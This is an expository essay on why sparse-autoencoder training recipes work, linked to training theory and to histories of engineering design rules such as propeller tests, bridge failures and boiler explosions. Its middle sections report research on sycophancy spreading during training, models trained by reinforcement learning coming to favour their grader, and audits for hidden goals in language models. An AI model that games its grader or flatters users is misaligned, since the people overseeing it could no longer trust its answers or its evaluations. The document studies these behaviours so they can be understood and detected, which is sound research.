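Share dead under TopK ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

Here t is the height, in standard deviations, that only k of the n shifts exceed. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is about 2.42. If γ = 5, then C/γ is 0.85, and the formulas give Φ(−0.85) ≈ 20% and Φ(1.57) ≈ 94%.

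| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead under TopK (k = 64, n = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 99.2% |

GPT-2 has a γ below 1 at the layer Simon and colleagues used, so ReLU causes practically no deaths there. The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and the predicted 98% matches the share that Simon and colleagues found dead before training.

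### How well the formula holds up

Simon and colleagues knew about AlphaFold3's dead features before they looked for a cause, so the fact that their explanation fits AlphaFold3 is only weak evidence for it. The evidence is stronger if the explanation also fits results it was not designed to explain.

They therefore compared γ with the share of dead features before training in 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The formulas contain nothing they could have adjusted to fit the data. The rank correlation, which is 1 if γ puts the layers in the right order, was 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths under TopK. This is strong support, although there were fewer than 454 independent tests, because many of the layers belong to the same model (47 to ESM3 alone).

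The formula can have a good rank correlation and still get the percentages wrong. In some layers of ESM3, 5% to 15% fewer features died by ReLU than the formula predicts. Activations in those layers occasionally take extreme values, so the responsive part can reach 8 standard deviations instead of about 4.3, which keeps some features from dying. Developers can check for extreme values beforehand and, if they find them, treat the prediction as an upper limit.

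Simon and colleagues also rescale every token's activations to the same length before measuring γ, and this step can reverse the result. When they left it out for DINOv3-7B, a vision model, the correlation was −0.61, so layers with a higher γ tended to have fewer dead features. They rescale because a few tokens with very large activations would otherwise inflate σ and hide the problem. Rescaling a token multiplies all of its scores by the same factor, so it can't change which features rank highest.

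Something else might still have caused the features to die in layers with a high γ, so Simon and colleagues changed γ directly in artificial data. Feature deaths followed the same curve whether they raised the average or reduced the variation around it. Subtracting the average prevented the deaths and improved the surviving features. In artificial data, the closest match to a true feature had a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 with the subtraction and 0.38 without it. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of the 187 biological concepts with the subtraction, while an SAE four times larger captured 73 without it.

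### When to subtract, and what to subtract

With the explanation, a developer can measure γ on a batch of activations before training anything and decide whether the subtraction is necessary. The subtraction made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small language models. A team that works only on models like these could drop the step and see no harm.

The explanation also suggests why one of Anthropic's later choices works. The January 2025 recipe sets the encoder's starting offsets so that each feature is active on a target share of inputs. The only reason Anthropic gave for this was a belief. Simon and colleagues point out that setting the offsets this way implicitly corrects for the average.

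It matters which average a team subtracts. Bricken and colleagues used the geometric median. For 15 of the 19 models, this is nearly the same as the ordinary mean, but in the other four, a few tokens with huge activations pull the mean away from the typical token. At one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a language model, 34.5% of features were dead at the start without any subtraction, 88.3% with the ordinary mean subtracted, and none with the geometric median subtracted. In three of these four models, subtracting the ordinary mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Someone signing off on an audit would therefore need to know which average the team subtracted.

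Having fewer dead features doesn't always make an SAE better, either. Rescaling each token's activations before training, another common step, cut dead features on ESM3 to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than one trained with no preparation.

### Why the auxiliary loss works only sometimes

Gao and colleagues' main remedy for dead features was AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. It helps on some models and hardly at all on others. Simon and colleagues explained this difference by tracking how dead features recover during training.

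Some features have positive scores but never make the top k. At first, the features in the top k learn to represent the average. Once they have, their activations fall and other features can take their places. On artificial data with γ = 20, this took about 200,000 training steps.

Features with negative scores on every input recover only if the SAE's offset b learns the average. When Simon and colleagues held b fixed, they never recovered. With γ at 5 or below, b reached 99% of the average within about 200,000 steps, but with γ at 30 or above, it had reached only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps. When the activations are large, a small change to a feature's weights has a large effect, while the effect of a change to b doesn't depend on their size. The features therefore learn the average before b does, which leaves little error for b to learn from.

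AuxK prevents new deaths but doesn't speed up b. When the highest activations fall, some live features drop below zero with them, and AuxK gives features near the cutoff enough training signal to stay positive. With γ between 10 and 20, this can lead to full recovery instead of permanent death. At 30 and above, most of the dead features had negative scores from the start, and AuxK can't give those any signal because it applies the ReLU first. Simon and colleagues suspect that ghost grads fail for a related reason, since the exponential of a very negative score is almost zero.

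These boundaries come from artificial data, and γ alone doesn't determine how fast a real model recovers. One layer of AlphaFold3 and one of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of features dead. After the same amount of training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% and ESM3 had 83%. AlphaFold3's average was 160 times larger in absolute terms, so b had much further to go. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 comes from runs in which the team chose the learning rate with the lowest error.)

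### Deaths with other causes

Mean subtraction failed on Evo1 because of a separate problem. Evo1 has 4,096 activations at the layer Simon and colleagues used, but 99% of the variation lies along 4 directions. On every input, TopK selects the features that happen to line up with those directions. Subtracting the average doesn't correct this imbalance, so 73% of features were still dead at the start.

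Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. As Simon and colleagues whitened Evo1's activations more strongly, the share of dead SAE features fell steadily from 73% to zero, which is good evidence that uneven variation was killing them. But whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variation now counts equally towards the reconstruction error. Saraswatula and Klindt reported in 2025 that whitening improved SAEs' scores on SAEBench, but some of SAEBench's measures are unreliable.

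To predict when mean subtraction won't be enough, Simon and colleagues use the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the variation is spread over. They recommend whitening if the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of activations. This threshold is much less secure than the formula for γ, because they read it off their results instead of deriving it. In their table of the worst layer in each model, eight layers are below 2%, and mean subtraction was enough for three of them. No other threshold would classify every layer correctly, because mean subtraction was enough for DINOv2-L at 1.30% but not for ESM3 at 1.44%. A threshold of 1.5% would do better, but it would still misclassify DINOv2-L.

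Wang and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in 2025, in the outputs of language models' attention layers. Their remedy starts the features in the directions where the activations vary most. They reported that it worked over a wide range of settings, with 768 directions as the default. On Evo1 it helped only with one or two directions, which means thousands of features start on the same line or plane. Both teams give much the same explanation, but the remedy stopped working where the imbalance was more extreme than Wang and colleagues had tested.

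Features can also die during training after a good start. In one SAE with the subtraction built in, a strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of the features. Adam can kill features too, because its running record of past gradients goes out of date while a feature is inactive. If the feature then activates briefly, Adam can make a large, badly aimed update that switches it off again. A variant of Adam that updates the record only for active features reduces these deaths.

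Anthropic published a partial explanation of dying features in February 2024. Neel Nanda, who replicated Anthropic's first large SAE study, had noticed that the encoder weights of nearly dead features all pointed in almost the same direction, even across random seeds. Anthropic traced this direction to weakly active neurons. Subtracting an offset from these neurons gave them a nearly constant value, which the encoder had learned to use to push scores down. Anthropic concluded that the underlying problem was the sparsity penalty, which kills features before they learn a useful direction.

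Simon and colleagues' account also centers on a constant that pushes scores below zero. But Anthropic studied how training uses such a constant in ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and it had no formula for predicting the deaths in another model. Simon and colleagues mostly studied TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. Both accounts are probably right, but about different deaths. A developer who knew only Anthropic's account would have reduced the penalty, which would not have helped on AlphaFold3.

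### Batch normalisation

A trick can also work for years while people give the wrong reason for it. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each activation inside the network being trained, it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. The network then applies a learned scale and offset.

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed batch normalisation to reduce internal covariate shift, which is the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers train. They argued that keeping the average and spread of these inputs steady would help. Networks did train faster with batch normalisation, and most researchers accepted the explanation.

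Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalised layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and much better than the network without normalisation. If stability were the reason for the benefit, the benefit should have disappeared when the noise was added.

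Covariate shift could also mean something broader than a changing average and spread, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much an update to the earlier layers changes the gradient for a later layer. Batch normalisation often increased this change. In a simplified 25-layer network without ReLUs, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated with batch normalisation and almost identical without it.

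"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient is still a good guide after a larger step. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less along the direction of a step with batch normalisation than without it. Other ways of rescaling the activations smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, even though they don't keep the activations' distribution steady.

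This explanation is better supported, but it isn't the only one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit comes from letting training adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately. Weight normalisation, a simpler method that also separates the two, speeds up training as well. Both effects could be real, and a test that rules out the old explanation doesn't show which new one is right.

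The mistake about covariate shift did little practical harm, because engineers could see that their networks trained faster. An auditor who uses an SAE and finds no hidden goal has no such result to look at, so it matters much more that the reason for trusting the SAE is correct.

The usual reason for using SAEs is also in dispute now. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped establish the idea of superposition but now argues that networks mostly don't use it. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% seemed to have one main job, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. Africa warns that the summary may contain misunderstandings, and deciding what counts as one job takes judgement. If Cammarata is right, SAE features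 could still match real concepts, but an auditor might do as well by reading the neurons directly, without the long recipe an SAE requires.

### Attempts at a general theory

A general theory of training might explain many tricks at once, but nobody has one yet. Zhao's survey, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the field as a family of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions. For example, one well-developed theory covers very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training. It can explain why training converges, but may not explain how networks learn features, which is what people who build SAEs and probes most need to know.

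Theorists have recently paid more attention to reinforcement learning, aiming to predict which habits training will strengthen. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced that these tests had become its second priority. It argued that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and that it needed to understand how deceptive behaviour arises.

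Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how any trait changes in one training update. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, such as 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other. Let ω be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before:

Change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait gained probability. E is the average over answers before the update, and Δs is any change in an answer's score. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the others' by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so sycophancy rises from 50% to 60%. George Price published the same equation in 1970, and biologists have used it to describe natural selection.

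Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely matched the rise in this behavior.

That close fit is expected, because the equation follows from the definitions and holds for any update. Calculating ω also requires the model after the update, so the equation can't be used to predict what training will do. It is still useful for diagnosis. A developer who has saved the model from before and after the update can check whether sycophancy grew because sycophantic answers gained probability, even though nobody rewarded them for being sycophantic.

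The equation is harder to apply to traits that researchers measure inside a model with a probe or an SAE. Training can change how the model represents the trait, so the same answer may get a different score afterwards, which would make Δs nonzero. The probe's reading could fall because the trait became rarer or because the probe no longer fits. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the layers after the one they measured. Developers who train a whole model can't assume that a probe built before training still works afterwards.

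Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the cause. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's starting tendencies affect the outcome, since training can amplify whatever is already common.

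Experiments could refute these predictions, whereas most explanations of training tricks don't make predictions that can be refuted. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader the longer they had trained by reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate this finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the original result. The two models' training may have differed in length or variety. If variety explains the different results, training Olmo on a wider range of tasks should produce the effect. Outside researchers could test this because the model is open.

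## Histories of engineering design rules

Engineers in other fields have often had to build things before anyone could explain why their methods worked. LeCun used a brief list of inventions to argue that this is normal. Historians have examined a few cases much more closely, and their work helps show how engineers knew how far they could trust a rule and what happened when they trusted it too far.

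*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (Vincenti, 1990) contains five case studies from aircraft engineering. Each follows one narrow problem over at least a decade and describes what the engineers knew at each stage and how they had learned it. According to *Walter G. Vincenti* (Corn, 2026), Vincenti had helped to design and run some of the first supersonic wind tunnels in the United States, and as a historian he rejected the idea that engineers merely apply what scientists discover.

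### Propeller tests without a theory

In 1916 aircraft designers had no reliable way to calculate how a propeller of a given shape would perform. Testing full-size propellers in flight was difficult, and Taylor, secretary of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), pointed out that mistakes risked people's lives. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1917) describes how he and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested small models in a wind tunnel instead.

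They carved 48 propellers out of sugar pine, each three feet across. They chose three values for the pitch, which is how far a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. They also chose two ways of distributing the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections, and then made every combination: 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. This let a designer see whether a wider blade helped at one pitch but not at another. Ablations that change one step at a time can miss such interactions. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe has 18 settings without a stated reason, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 training runs.

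The results would have been of little use without a rule for applying them to full-size propellers. Durand used a law of similarity. If V is the speed of the aircraft, N the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter, two propellers of the same shape should perform alike whenever they have the same value of

V / ND

A propeller's advance ratio is the distance the aircraft moves in one turn of the propeller, divided by the propeller's diameter. In Durand's example, an eight-foot propeller turns 1,200 times a minute (20 times a second) on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour (105.6 feet per second), so the ratio is 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-per-hour wind has the same ratio at about 1,780 turns a minute. Durand looked up the model's measured performance at 0.66, scaled it up, and predicted that the full-size propeller would produce 347 pounds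 of thrust at an efficiency of 74%.

The law greatly reduced the testing needed. Testing 48 shapes at every combination of five flying speeds, five rates of turning and five diameters would take 6,000 runs, but under the law one curve per shape is enough.

Nobody could fully justify the law, however. Durand listed some fifteen variables that might affect a propeller, and a model cannot match the original on all of them. The three-foot model reproduces the effects of the air's viscosity only if its diameter multiplied by the wind speed equals the original's, which would take a wind of 192 miles per hour. To reproduce the effects of compressing the air, it needs the original's wind speed of 72 miles per hour. The model can meet both conditions only if it is the same size as the original. Durand left out viscosity on the grounds that the air around a propeller is already very turbulent, and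 for most purposes he also left out compressibility and the bending of the blades. He wrote that only experience could show how far these omissions were justified.

Durand and Lesley then tested models of the same shape in four sizes, from 30 to 48 inches, and got nearly the same performance curves. In 1924 they had five full-size propellers flown at Langley Field in Virginia. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports that the efficiencies were close to those of the models, but that thrust and power were both 6% to 10% higher than the models had predicted. Part of this gap may have come from the measurements, since they had to work out the thrust from the aircraft's drag and rate of climb, and the engine lost about 3.5% of its power during the tests.

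The agreement on efficiency did not hold in later flights with five other propellers. Mixson (1928) found efficiencies consistently lower than in model tests, probably because the blade tips moved faster. At the speeds in Durand's example, the tips of the full-size propeller move at about 340 miles per hour and the model's at 190. Compressibility begins to matter as tips get closer to the speed of sound, which is about 760 miles per hour. Durand had listed compressibility among the variables he neglected, and it probably set the limit on the law's range of validity.

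Theory could not yet replace the tests. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, a NACA report by the same two engineers, calls the corrections that the calculations needed "far from satisfactory". But the tests gave theorists a pattern to explain. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* found that, under flight conditions, the speed of the air behind the propeller formed a straight line when plotted against the speed of the blade tips, with both divided by the flying speed.

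### When theory or a good test result misled designers

A theory that leaves something out can also mislead designers. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes an example from his own years at the wind tunnel. In 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology calculated the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speeds. Each wing was thickest along a ridge, and Puckett's theory predicted that moving the ridge well forward would greatly reduce the drag.

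Vincenti's team built one wing with the ridge halfway back and another with the ridge 20% of the way back. According to Puckett's theory, the second should have had less drag, but it had more. The theory left out friction, which is much greater where the air flows turbulently. To see where the flow was turbulent, the team coated both wings with a liquid that was mostly glycerin, ran the wind tunnel, and dusted the wings with talcum powder. Turbulent air dries a surface faster, so the powder stuck only where the flow had been smooth. Smooth flow covered about three-quarters of the wing with the ridge halfway back, but only a quarter of the other. Moving the ridge forward reduced drag in the theory, but it also made more of the flow turbulent, which increased friction.

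The Davis wing, another case study in Vincenti's book, shows a different problem: a product's success may not show whether a particular trick used in it worked. In the late 1930s an independent inventor, David Davis, offered a wing profile that he had derived by dubious reasoning. It did so well in a wind tunnel that the testers suspected their equipment, and Consolidated Aircraft used it on the B-24 bomber. The profile probably did well because it happened to keep the flow smooth over much of the wing. This is possible on a polished model, but probably not on a factory-built bomber with rivets and dirt. The B-24 flew well, but its wing was also unusually long and narrow, which reduces drag whatever the profile.

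### Rules from the shop floor

Ordinary rivets have domed heads that stick out into the airflow. As aircraft became faster in the 1930s, designers wanted rivets that sat flush with the surface. A flush rivet has a cone-shaped head that fits into a matching hollow. *Drilling Rivet Holes*, a US Navy training text, describes making the hollow either by cutting into the sheet or by pressing the sheet into a dimple. Workers sometimes dimple the top sheet and cut into the one below.

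The angle of the cone was a compromise. Early manufacturers used angles from 78 to 130 degrees. If the head is twice as wide as the shank, and the shank has diameter d, the head's depth is

h = d / (2 tan(θ/2))

where θ is the angle. For a shank 3.2 mm across, this gives 2.0 mm at 78 degrees, 1.3 mm at 100 and 0.7 mm at 130. A deep head doesn't fit in a thin sheet, and a shallow one holds the sheet less firmly. Manufacturers eventually settled on 100 degrees. Nobody derived that number from a theory. Several companies arrived at it through trial, strength tests and exchanges with each other, and Vincenti treats the case as one of technical knowledge that engineers produced without science.

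Much of the difficulty was in production. *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (Berlin, 1939) aims to identify the tools a factory needed and deliberately leaves out aerodynamics and strength. Flush riveting also took considerable skill, some of it tacit. But workers and inspectors could see or feel a badly seated rivet at once, and could test a joint's strength by pulling a sample apart. Because this feedback was fast and reliable, a rule didn't need much theory behind it. SAE developers also had fast feedback, but it mostly measured reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to whether the features are right.

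Vincenti divides what engineers know into six kinds: basic design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and ways of going about design. Stacey, Eckert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* that methods, meaning explicit procedures that people can teach and follow, don't fit properly into any of the six. They also note that Vincenti admitted a bias towards aeronautics and towards design over production and maintenance. Their objection matters for SAEs because an SAE recipe is mostly a method. A team can know every step of the recipe and still have no data on where it works, and Vincenti's scheme has a clear place for the data but not for the steps.

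### The Britannia Bridge

In the 1840s the engineer Robert Stephenson had to build a railway bridge across the Menai Strait in Wales, with spans of about 450 feet. Corn recounts that the engineers rejected a suspension bridge because they feared the weight and vibration of trains. Stephenson proposed running the trains inside two enormous box beams made of riveted iron plates. His team had almost no experience to go on, and a short 1978 book by Vincenti and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg describes how it got the knowledge it needed.

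William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson began by breaking small tubes of different shapes. The thin-walled tubes often buckled along the top, whereas engineers accustomed to cast iron expected a beam to tear along the bottom, because cast iron is weak when stretched. The team then built a 75-foot model at one-sixth scale and loaded it until a part failed. They repaired and strengthened that part and loaded the model again, repeating this until it could carry more than twice its original load.

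Scaling up a beam was harder than scaling up a propeller. Making a beam six times larger in every direction multiplies its weight by 216 but the area of metal that carries the weight by only 36, so the stress from its own weight is six times higher. A model that easily supports itself is little evidence that a full-size beam will, so the team had to load the model far beyond its own weight. As a precaution, Stephenson also built towers tall enough to hold supporting chains, but the chains turned out to be unnecessary.

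The bridge opened in 1850 and served until a fire ruined the tubes in 1970. Vincenti noted that what the team had learned about thin-walled metal structures later helped designers of all-metal aircraft. The tests showed Stephenson how this type of beam fails, which mattered more for his decision than the general theory of buckling he still lacked.

### Why medieval proportions worked

Medieval masons used design rules for centuries without any theory of structures. *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (Hammack, 2021) describes a rule that the wall supporting an arch should be a little more than a fifth as thick as the arch's span. A mason who couldn't read or do arithmetic could apply this with a rope. He laid the rope along the curve of the arch, folded it into thirds, and marked the point one-third of the way up from the wall. He then stretched a straight line from that point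 down to the top of the wall and continued it for the same distance. The horizontal distance covered by the extension was the thickness he needed. This method gives 25% of the span for a semicircular arch and 23% for a pointed arch whose sides each have a radius equal to the span.

The engineer Jacques Heyman explained in the 1960s why rules like this are sound. One might expect a very tall stone building to crush the stones at the bottom. The stress at the foot of a column is its density times gravity times its height, so for a stone column 100 metres high,

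stress = 2,400 × 9.8 × 100 ≈ 2.4 million pascals, or 2.4 MPa

Ordinary building stone can withstand about 40 MPa, or 17 times as much. According to Hammack, a column would have to be 6,500 feet tall to crush its own base, while the spire of Salisbury Cathedral reaches 404 feet. Heyman estimated that even the most heavily loaded cathedral piers were stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's strength.

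Masonry usually fails by becoming unstable. An arch pushes its supports apart, joints open, and the stones turn about their edges like hinges. The structure can stand if there is a path for the forces down through the stones that stays inside the masonry. Doubling every dimension makes every stone eight times heavier, so all the forces grow by the same factor and the path keeps the same position relative to the stones. For example, Heyman calculated that a semicircular arch has to be about a tenth as thick as its radius to carry its own weight, whether the radius is 5 metres or 20.

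A rule of proportion was therefore the right kind of rule, and it worked even at untried sizes. But the masons didn't know this, and in 1200 nobody could have told their rule from one that would fail at the next size up using only the record of past buildings. The rule also stopped being valid as soon as the material changed. Hammack says that a skyscraper designed by it would collapse under its own weight, probably during construction.

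The record of past buildings also makes the rules look more reliable than they were. Hammack writes that only a small fraction of cathedrals collapsed, but historians reconstructed the masons' rules from fifteenth-century pamphlets and from measurements of cathedrals, mostly ones still standing. If a master mason used a bad rule and the vault fell during construction, his successors probably rebuilt it and the rule disappeared. Heyman's analysis is valuable because it doesn't depend on counting the cathedrals that survived.

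### The collapse at Beauvais

Beauvais Cathedral in northern France is the best-known exception. Builders finished its choir, with vaults about 48 metres high, in 1272, and part of it collapsed in 1284. People have often blamed the collapse on the choir's height.

A column of that height puts only about 1.1 MPa on its base, so crushing can't explain the collapse. Heyman favoured a slow process in which mortar shrank and shifted the load onto slender supports that then broke. Robert Mark, who studied plastic models of the cathedral under polarised light, thought wind had repeatedly cracked the upper buttressing. The builders added piers between the original ones and rebuilt the vaults to about the same height, and the choir is still standing. So the height alone did not cause the collapse, although the original supports may have been too slender or too far apart for it.

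The case weakens the argument for relying on past performance alone. Heyman suggested that a masonry structure that stands for five minutes after the builders remove the wooden supports will stand for 500 years, provided that the ground doesn't move. The choir stood for only twelve years. Heyman's proportions apply to stone that keeps its shape, but slow changes in the mortar or damage from wind can alter the structure.

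### Bridges that outgrew their rules

Size matters for iron and steel structures in a way it doesn't for masonry, and their designers often worked much closer to the limits of the material. In "Structural Accidents and Their Causes", Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker (1977) studied four bridges that failed after similar designs had succeeded for a time. Henry Petroski made their argument widely known. In the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, Petroski (2000) explains that when a design works, engineers tend to remove what looks like excess strength to save money.

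The Dee Bridge in Chester was one of Stephenson's cast-iron railway bridges, which he strengthened with wrought-iron bars. It collapsed under a train in 1847, after workers had added gravel to protect the deck from hot cinders. Dozens of similar bridges had stood for about a decade, but the Dee was the longest yet, and its strength was only about 1.5 times the expected load. Other prominent engineers told the official inquiry that they allowed for 3 to 7 times. Sibly and Walker argue that the long girder twisted sideways, which shorter ones had been too stiff to do. Other investigators have since attributed the collapse to a crack that grew from a sharp corner in the casting. The two explanations would lead to different design rules, and the remaining evidence may never settle which is right.

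The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a gale in 1879 while a train was crossing it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had built successful iron viaducts on tall piers but made almost no allowance for wind on this one. The inquiry also found bad castings and poor maintenance, so the collapse is a weaker example of engineers extending a design rule too far.

A cantilever bridge with an 1,800-foot span collapsed at Quebec in 1907 during construction. The designers had underestimated its weight, and the main parts under compression buckled because they were too slender. Buckling had not been a danger in heavier, stubbier cantilever bridges.

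The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge near Seattle, collapsed in a 42-mile-per-hour wind in 1940, a few months after it opened. Its designers had calculated how far a steady wind would push the deck sideways, but had not considered that wind could make the deck twist and keep adding energy to the motion. This effect hardly mattered for wide, heavy bridges, but the Tacoma deck was only 39 feet wide for a span of 2,800 feet. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so the designers could have learned of the danger from earlier failures.

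The usual lesson is that engineers shouldn't go far beyond what has worked before. The table compares two failures with two successes that are easy to leave out of this account.

| Bridge | Span | Longest earlier span of its type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth, 1890 | 1,710 feet | About half as long | Still standing |
| Quebec, 1907 | 1,800 feet | 1,710 feet | Collapsed during construction |
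| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 feet | 1,800 feet | Still standing |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 feet | 4,200 feet | Collapsed within months |

The two bridges that nearly doubled the previous record span survived. Of the two that collapsed, Quebec exceeded the record by 5%, and Tacoma Narrows was well short of it. The important change at Tacoma Narrows was in slenderness. A consulting engineer who reviewed the design warned that the deck was far narrower for its length than experience supported and recommended widening it, but the designers kept it narrow. Four bridges can't establish that large increases in span are safer than small ones, although engineers who know they are attempting a large increase may well test more and allow a larger safety margin, as Stephenson did with the Britannia Bridge.

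The same problem affects any claim about a tool's range of validity. A team might consider a new language model similar to earlier ones because it has about the same number of layers, when the ratio γ is what matters for dead features. Case histories are good for showing that a neglected variable can matter, and how. They can't give a failure rate, because that would also require counting the equally slender bridges that stayed up.

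### The thirty-year pattern

Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures occurred about thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940. The series continued in 1970, when steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. The proposed explanation is that thirty years is about one professional generation, so by the time of each failure, the engineers who remembered why the original designers were cautious had retired.

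This regularity looks less impressive if one considers how the bridges were selected. Suspension bridges also collapsed at Angers in France in 1850, killing more than 200 soldiers, and at Point Pleasant in West Virginia in 1967. Railway bridges failed with heavy loss of life at Ashtabula in Ohio in 1876 and at Münchenstein in Switzerland in 1891. Adding these four gives gaps that range from 3 to 33 years. One can exclude some of them because they were not new types of bridge that designers had gradually extended, but the Tay Bridge's inclusion is doubtful for the same reason.

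A rough calculation shows how easily such a pattern can arise by chance. Suppose failures serious enough to make the list happen at random, on average once a decade, and any failure within three years of a predicted date counts as a hit. The chance of at least one failure in the seven-year window around each date is then 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. The chance of three hits in a row after 1847 is about one in eight, or about four in ten if there are on average two such failures a decade. This calculation assumes the interval and starting date were fixed in advance, but someone looking through the record can choose both afterwards, which makes a pattern easier to find.

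The fairest test of the general argument is Petroski's suggestion in the 1990s that the next failure would come around 2000, with cable-stayed bridges a likely candidate. The decks of these bridges hang directly from towers by straight cables, and their longest spans had just increased by about 50%. No major cable-stayed bridge collapsed. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, did sway alarmingly when it opened in June 2000, because pedestrians fell into step with its sideways motion. Its designers had not anticipated this, which fits the general argument. But it was a suspension bridge, it didn't collapse, and nobody died, so it fits Petroski's prediction only on a considerably looser reading.

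The explanation also fits the cases badly. Petroski describes Theodore Cooper, the chief engineer at Quebec, as near the end of a distinguished career. Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, had worked on nearly every record-breaking suspension bridge since 1900. He cited his experience and theories as reasons not to widen the deck. Both men had plenty of experience, but with bridges in which the dangerous kind of failure had not yet appeared.

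### Boiler explosions

Steam boilers failed far more often than large bridges, which gave people many more failures to learn from. Software safety specialist Nancy Leveson compared boilers with computers in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (1992). James Watt opposed high-pressure steam as too dangerous, but after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers adopted it because it allowed smaller, more powerful engines. Between 1816 and 1848, explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people.

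Part of the physics was simple. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

so doubling the pressure doubles the stress, and so does losing half the thickness to rust. But engineers didn't know how much strength hot iron lost or what happened when the water ran low. Some believed that boilers exploded because water broke down into hydrogen, which then caught fire. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments, with federal money, that refuted the hydrogen theory and measured the strength of iron at different temperatures.

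In 1852, American law required inspections, licences for engineers, and a test in which each boiler had to hold water at one and a half times its working pressure. The test checks the actual boiler people will use, so it doesn't require an explanation of every explosion. But a boiler can pass and later rust or run dry. Explosions continued, and the one on the steamboat Sultana in 1865 killed more than a thousand people.

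Leveson argued that engineers were putting software in charge of dangerous machinery faster than they were learning to make it safe, as earlier engineers had done with high-pressure steam. The comparison is persuasive about the commercial pressure and the delay in setting standards, but less persuasive about the remedy. Pressure is a single number, so an inspector can test a boiler above its normal level and know that it will also hold at lower ones. Programs, and language models that may hide a goal, have no obvious equivalent, because passing a harder test doesn't guarantee good behavior on every easier one. Boiler explosions were also public, whereas a failed search for a hidden objective looks the same as a successful search of a safe model, so the failures leave no record to learn from.

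### What a margin covers

Petroski notes that engineers sometimes call a factor of safety a factor of ignorance, only partly as a joke. The right size depends on how good the theory, materials and workmanship are, and a single design can have several factors. For example, an aircraft should have a larger factor of safety against its wings breaking off than against dents in its body.

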